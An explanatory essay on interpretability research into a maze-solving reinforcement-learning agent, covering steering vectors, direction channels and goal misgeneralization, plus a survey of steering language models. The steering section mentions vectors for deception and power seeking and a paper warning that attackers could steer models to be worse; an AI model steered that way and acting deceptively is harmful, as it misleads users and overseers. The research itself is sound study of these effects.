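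The team also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same forward pass. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, as if each edit had its usual effect. Turner found this stunning. It is a little less surprising because the cheese vector changes activations around the cheese and the top-right vector changes activations around the corner, so they barely overlap at this layer when the cheese is far from the corner. They could still have interfered in later layers, where the network combines information from across the maze, but they did not in the example shown. The heading in the paper's appendix is suitably limited to the claim that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere.

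### Is there a separate goal of reaching the corner?

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right, and that adding the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower that priority and make the mouse less drawn to the corner.

Commenters on Turner's post suggested instead that the top-right vector changes what the network perceives. The two mazes used to compute the vector differ in whether a path leads to the corner, so adding it may make the network see such a path. Subtracting it would then have nothing to remove in a maze without one. One commenter objected that the network presumably uses the path to compute an attraction to the top right, and that subtracting this attraction should have an effect whether or not there is a path. The failure of subtraction then suggests that the edit affects the perceived path rather than the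 attraction. A similar edit in a later layer might affect the attraction, but nobody in the exchange reported trying it.

The definitions of the vectors favor the perceptual account. On the starting square, adding the top-right vector to the original maze's activations gives exactly the activations for the maze with the path, and subtracting the cheese vector gives exactly those for the maze without cheese. Both edits work. Adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector fail, and these edits take the activations beyond those for either maze in the pair, to something like a maze with twice the cheese or one with even less of a path than no path. This is roughly the asymmetry to expect if the vectors carry facts about the maze. By the same arithmetic, subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that has a path to the corner would restore the original maze's activations at the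 start, and the mouse should be less drawn to the corner.

These results are consistent with a corner goal. When the team removes the cheese, or hides it with the cheese vector, the mouse still heads competently towards the top right, so something in the network takes it there without the cheese. The top-right vector doesn't isolate whatever causes this, and its failure to repel the mouse doesn't show that the goal is absent, because an edit that changes the apparent layout of the maze would leave a corner goal untouched.

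### The conjecture about language models

Turner hoped from the start that the method would be useful beyond the maze agent. Mini and colleagues proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", which holds that adding and subtracting activations can deeply change safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining it. For example, one might run a language model on prompts that lead it to be nice and prompts that don't, take the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and add it to later forward passes. Perhaps one could also subtract a vector for deception.

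In January 2023, Turner estimated a 60% chance that such edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes. He lowered the estimate to 35% on March 4, after other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% on March 9, after the top-right vector and some related work. He considered it a separate question whether the method would work deeply or reliably.

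By 2024 Turner considered the conjecture true, citing later work in which he and others steered the language models GPT-2 and Llama 2. Research since then supports the modest version, that adding vectors can change how a language model behaves, but the method has been unreliable. In 2025, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results varied substantially. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says early optimism faded as researchers found that success also depends on the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives one reason, which is that a single vector works well only when the differences between the paired examples used to compute it point in much the same direction.

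*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that some of the properties Turner cared about, including deception and power seeking, are among the easier ones to steer, while steering a model to follow complex formatting rules often fails. The paper treats this as alarming because an attacker could use steering vectors to make a model worse.

A vector may also do something other than its name suggests, as in the maze. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to reduce flattery and found that it suppressed agreement in general, including agreement with true statements. Side effects depend heavily on the method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one way of steering Llama 3.3 towards honesty lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 points, while another kept the score within about 3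 points of the unsteered model's.

The simplest alternative to steering a language model is to give it a written instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models from 2024. No form of activation steering expressed the desired concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere. Methods that trained their edits tended to do better than simple differences in activations, like the cheese vector. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors for Gemini 1.5 that raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10%, but prompting caught up when a new version of the model came out, and they ended the project.

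## How the last layers choose a direction, and why it is often the corner

To choose a step, the network has to combine the cheese's location with the layout of the walls somewhere after the cheese-tracking channels, because the path to cheese up and to the left of the mouse may start to the right. In July 2023, a participant in ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, looked for the result of this combination in the last convolutional layer of the network that Mini and colleagues had studied. Everything that influences the mouse's move passes through this layer, since only fully connected layers come after it.

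### A channel for "up" and a channel for "right"

The ARENA researcher started the search with two mazes that differ by a single wall. In the first, the route to the cheese begins with a step up, and in the second with a step to the right. An activation that is the same in both mazes can't distinguish between those steps, so the researcher looked for activations that changed a lot and found channel 121. Rotating both mazes gave eight in all. The sum of the channel's activations was above 35 in the two mazes where the route led up, and no more than 10.4 in the other six.

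The pattern also appeared in random mazes. When the cheese was in the training region, a sum above 30 meant that the route to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a sum above 30 was a much less reliable sign that the route led up, but the mouse at a decision square still went up in about 95% of those cases.

Channel 73 behaves the same way for "right", with numbers so similar that the researcher checked three times for a mistake. The table covers mazes where the mouse is on the decision square and channel 73 sums to more than 30.

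| Where the cheese is | Where a step right leads | Mouse goes right | Mouse does not go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | To the cheese | 98% | 0% |
| Inside the training region | To the corner | 0% | 2% |
| Outside the training region | To the cheese | 33% | 0% |
| Outside the training region | To the corner | 65% | 2% |

The mouse went right in 98% of mazes, both when the cheese was inside the training region and when it was outside. Going right led to the cheese in 98% of the first group but only 33% of the second. The layers after channel 73 seem to respond to it in the same way in both groups, so the failure comes from whatever activates the channel.

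The 33% is probably lower than the share of all direction signals that point to the cheese. The corner lies up and to the right of nearly every square, so the branch to the corner will more often start with a step up or right, and the branch to cheese elsewhere with a step left or down. Selecting forks with a strong "right" signal therefore tends to select forks where right leads to the corner. A channel for "left" might point to the cheese much more often. The two groups of mazes also differ in how far the decision square is from the cheese and the corner, which is less on average when the cheese is in the training region. The researcher mentioned this difference but did not correct for it.

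### Switching off the "up" channel

Channel 121 might be high whenever the mouse is about to go up, but not cause the move. To test this, the researcher put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, where going up is rarely useful, and let the agent play them both normally and with the channel set to zero. These mazes were 15×15 because the agent very rarely reaches the bottom right of a 25×25 maze.

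If the channel pushes the mouse up, removing it should help, and success did rise from 40% to 52%. Only the modified agent found the cheese in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the original did in 3.5%. Some of these differences come from the random draws that pick each move, but those draws are equally likely to help either agent, so a gap this large is good evidence that the channel affects behavior.

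This result is weaker evidence that the channel's effect is specifically "go up". Zeroing the channel might instead weaken the mouse's pull towards the top right, which would also help it reach the bottom right. Repeating the experiment with the cheese in the top-left corner would help separate the two explanations, because losing an "up" signal should make that cheese harder to reach, while a weaker pull towards the top right should make it easier.

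### Do many small pushes add up to a choice?

Other channels in the layer also seem to stand for directions. Channel 21 is high when the route leads down or left, channel 112 when it leads left, and channel 123 when it leads down. The researcher checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the other readings are provisional. (Numbering starts afresh in each layer, so channel 7 here, which seems to mean "up or right", is unrelated to the cheese-tracking channel 7.)

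The researcher proposed that many components respond to different things in the image and each pushes for a move. Some push towards the cheese and others towards the corner. The last layers combine the pushes, and the mouse goes wherever the total is larger. In the simplest version, if x_i is the activity of component i and w_i,a is how strongly it favors move a, the most probable move is the one with the largest

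push(a) = Σ_i w_i,a × x_i

The hypothesis is hard to refute when stated this generally, because the final layer of an ordinary policy network computes a weighted sum for each possible move whether the agent has two goals, one or none. The more interesting claim is that the cheese and the corner are still competing goals when the information reaches the last layers.

The figures for channel 73 give some reason to doubt this. If the competition were still open, a strong "right" signal should often lose to a strong signal for another direction, but the mouse went right 98% of the time. Earlier layers may already have settled most of these choices. Weaker signals could still compete, and something did override channel 73 in the few training-region mazes where it pointed to the corner. A better test would use forks where right leads to the cheese and up leads to the corner. If channels 73 and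 121 are both active at those forks, the direction is still undecided when the signals reach the last layers.

The researcher acknowledged other limits. Setting 16 seemingly important channels to zero changed many of the mouse's moves in one maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so the relevant information must be spread over many channels. Zeroing is also a poor test for channels that are never near zero, such as channel 7, whose sum ranges from about 20 to 55. The study also did not explain why the direction channels respond to the route to the corner. Channel 121 points to the cheese less often when the cheese is far from the corner, which matches the mouse's behavior but does not explain the cause.

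A commenter said the proposal resembles shard theory, and the researcher agreed, though they had not had the theory in mind. Shard theory holds that training gives an agent several goals, or "shards", that become active in different situations, instead of one fixed objective. Each shard consists of smaller circuits, and the situations where the agent was rewarded in the past help predict when the shard will be active.

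Both accounts have several components that become active in different situations and jointly determine the move. But "up" is not a goal, and channel 73 points to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. If the agent has a cheese shard and a corner shard, these channels are more likely to be outputs that both shards use than shards themselves. Shard theory also has a mixed record on this agent. Mini and colleagues used it to predict that visual closeness to the cheese would matter after accounting for path length, but this effect is the least secure of the three in their regression.

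### Saliency maps from a few mazes

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same collection. They used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output, and looked at the probabilities of the mouse's moves in mazes they chose or drew.

In a maze without cheese, the agent went up with a probability above 80%. This could have been a general habit of going up, so the next test used a maze where going up competed with a step left that led towards the top right. The agent went left with a probability of 96%. In another maze, with cheese at the bottom left, it went right with a probability of 69%, and the saliency map highlighted the mouse and the top-right region much more than the cheese.

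They also considered whether the corner might be a subgoal that the mouse visits on the way to the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should set off for the cheese. Instead, its probability of going down was about 51%, and its probability of going left, towards the cheese, was below 10%. Each of these results comes from a single maze, so they illustrate the corner's pull but are little evidence of how often the mouse goes there instead of to the cheese.

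Their work on the early layers is more suggestive. In the first convolutional layer, they saw no channel that clearly marked the mouse or the cheese. But grouping grid positions by their activations across all 64 channels let them distinguish positions associated with the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. A combination of channels can therefore carry information that someone inspecting the channels one at a time would miss.

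In the next convolutional layer, Trim and Grayston thought they saw the beginnings of a flood fill, an algorithm that spreads outwards from a starting point through connected squares. "Mouse goes right" seemed to spread along one path from the mouse and "mouse goes up" along another. A network whose layers pass information only a short distance could use this to work out where each first step leads. They cautioned that the patterns were fuzzy and needed more investigation, and they did not connect them to the direction channels at the other end of the network.

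### Looking for a value estimate

An agent could also estimate how much reward each direction will bring and choose the better one. In 2024, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for such estimates in agents trained with PPO to play Pong (*Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*). Most of their work concerned an agent with separate networks for choosing moves and estimating future reward.

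One study of Pong agents used probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity off a network's activations. One kind of probe used no labels. It searched for a quantity that changes sign when the same moment is viewed from the other player's side, since one player's gain in Pong is the other's loss. This probe found the value estimate in late layers of the value network. In the policy network, it mostly found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Only probes trained on the value network's outputs could recover the value estimate from the policy network.

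That is weak evidence that the policy network uses value to choose moves, because a supervised probe can succeed by combining facts such as the ball's position. Dumas and colleagues also had no numerical measure of how well their probes matched the true value. The experiment would be even harder to interpret in the maze agent, where the critic and the policy share all the convolutional layers. Those layers must carry information about future reward so that the critic can predict it, whether or not that information affects the mouse's moves.

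### An agent with several targets

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town applied similar methods to an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game. The agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks and reach a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers instead of the maze agent's fifteen.

The Heist agent seems to use the same channels for every target, at different levels of activation, whereas the maze agent has channels that track the cheese. The student placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of a T-shaped maze and recorded how the average activation of each channel changed as the agent moved. The curves for different objects had nearly the same shape, with average correlations of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next, but were shifted up or down. Adding a constant to every activation in a layer could change the agent's target.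 In a maze without locks, the unmodified agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. With 4.8 added to every activation in a late layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time.

Probes on each layer suggested an order of processing like the maze agent's, with the target identified before the direction:

| Layer | Accuracy for the current target | Accuracy for the direction |
|---|---|---|
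| Second convolutional layer probed | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Third convolutional layer probed | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Fourth convolutional layer probed | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected layer | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected layer | 76.8% | 67.3% |

Information about the target and the direction is less cleanly separated across layers than the thesis suggests. Target information appears early and fades later, but a probe on the third convolutional layer predicts the direction almost as well as a probe on the second fully connected layer.

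The comparison with the maze agent has other limits. Most of the results come from one saved copy of a much smaller network. Many successful edits to single positions used activations beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal values, and adding a constant everywhere also takes the network outside its usual range. Zero is a normal value, so setting activations to zero in chosen parts of the maze gives better evidence. This edit made the agent avoid those parts and go elsewhere. But because the keys have a fixed order, the Heist agent never had to choose between an intended goal and a location that usually coincided with it.

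### Why might training leave a pull towards the corner?

The ARENA researcher's self-described "wild guess" was that the agent first learns to head for the top right, since this usually brings it near the cheese, and later learns to go for the cheese itself. They suggested that nothing removes the old habit once the agent succeeds almost every time. Training ran for a fixed 200 million steps, although the researcher supposed it ended at this point. The habit could survive the further training anyway, because PPO makes little change when moves turn out about as well as expected.

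A simpler explanation is that reaching the cheese and reaching the corner earned the same reward in training, and the network happened to learn the wrong goal. In the comments on the post by Mini and colleagues, Turner argued that this explains the n = 1 network, whose cheese was always in the corner, but not the n = 5 network, because reaching the top right 5×5 region earns nothing by itself. Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals, some of which would not maximize reward if pursued alone.

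Turner also took the result as evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning selects for reward first and that a network's built-in tendencies only break ties. Turner argued that, on that view, training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese. Another commenter asked whether anyone holds that view, saying it would imply that training almost always produces networks that memorize their training data, which the commenter had never seen anyone predict.

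Turner's second conclusion has a more direct problem. Rewards in training affect behavior only in the training mazes, and the n = 5 agent reaches the cheese essentially every time the cheese is in the training region. An agent that goes to cheese near the corner, and otherwise heads for the corner, therefore loses almost no reward in training. Turner is right that "go to the corner" does not describe the agent, but its behavior is compatible with a strong preference for policies that earn high reward.

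### When training penalizes the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a condition under which training on reward can still produce the wrong goal. Suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and the intended and unintended goals require different behavior in a share α of the training mazes. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal then loses at most α in average reward. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, the agent can end up with the unintended goal.

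The paper tested this by training new agents in 13×13 mazes, with the cheese exactly in the top-left corner in most mazes and placed randomly in the rest. Ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of the mazes had randomly placed cheese. The paper also tried methods that favor mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and what the agent gets. An agent that ignores cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods train it on such mazes more often. With them, randomly placing the cheese in 1% of mazes was enough to prevent corner-seeking. This is good evidence that a corner goal can survive because training rarely penalizes it.

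The n = 5 network's training region, by contrast, has at least nine free squares in all but the smallest mazes, so the cheese was away from the exact corner in at least eight mazes out of nine. Going to the corner and staying there would often have failed, unless the cheese lay on the way. Training therefore strongly favored seeking cheese within the region, but barely favored seeking it elsewhere. It also only slightly discouraged detours through the corner, since an extra 20 steps reduced the reward by about 2%.

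Another experiment in the paper bears on the early-habit guess. Here the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the unintended goal was to reach the dish. When the two were apart in 0.1% of the mazes, agents trained in the ordinary way gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When they were apart even less often, ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million. So an unwanted goal can fade with more training if the training penalizes it often enough. Ordinary training was fairly robust when the dish occupied one input channel, like the cheese, but agents were much more likely to pursue the dish when extra channels made it more prominent.

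### Can an early habit persist?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested whether early goals survive later training. They trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, then trained some of them further with a different object. Afterwards, they presented the agents with pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first.

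Agents kept their preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also valued crosses. When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Their model of this gives each feature a value, and training adjusts the values until the goal object is worth some target amount V. If every feature is equally easy to learn and features do not affect one another, the new values are

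w_new = w_old + [(V − φ · w_old) / ‖φ‖²] φ

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature. Suppose V is 2 and all values start at zero. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a value of 1 each. A blue cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to blue and 0.5 to cross. Blue ends at 1.5, diamond stays at 1, and cross reaches only 0.5, half of what it would have reached without the first stage.

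Something similar could have happened in the maze. If heading for the top right already brought the mouse close to most of the cheese, it would have had less to gain by learning to seek the cheese itself. But the analogy is loose. Brown and Young did not test locations as goals, they trained each agent only once, and their clearest cases of persistence come from training where the old object was absent in the second stage. The maze agent trained in a single stage with the corner always present, and it sometimes lost reward by choosing the corner over the cheese.

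Their results also suggest that being learned first may matter less than the early-habit guess implies. A version of the model that ignores the order of the stages had an average error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's 0.151, while one that uses only the last stage had an error of 0.204. The mouse may therefore head for the corner more because doing so was often rewarded than because it learned to do so early. Saved copies of the maze network from different points in training could help test this. If the early-habit guess is right, early copies should head for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere in the training region, and the "up" and "right" channels should start to track the cheese only later.
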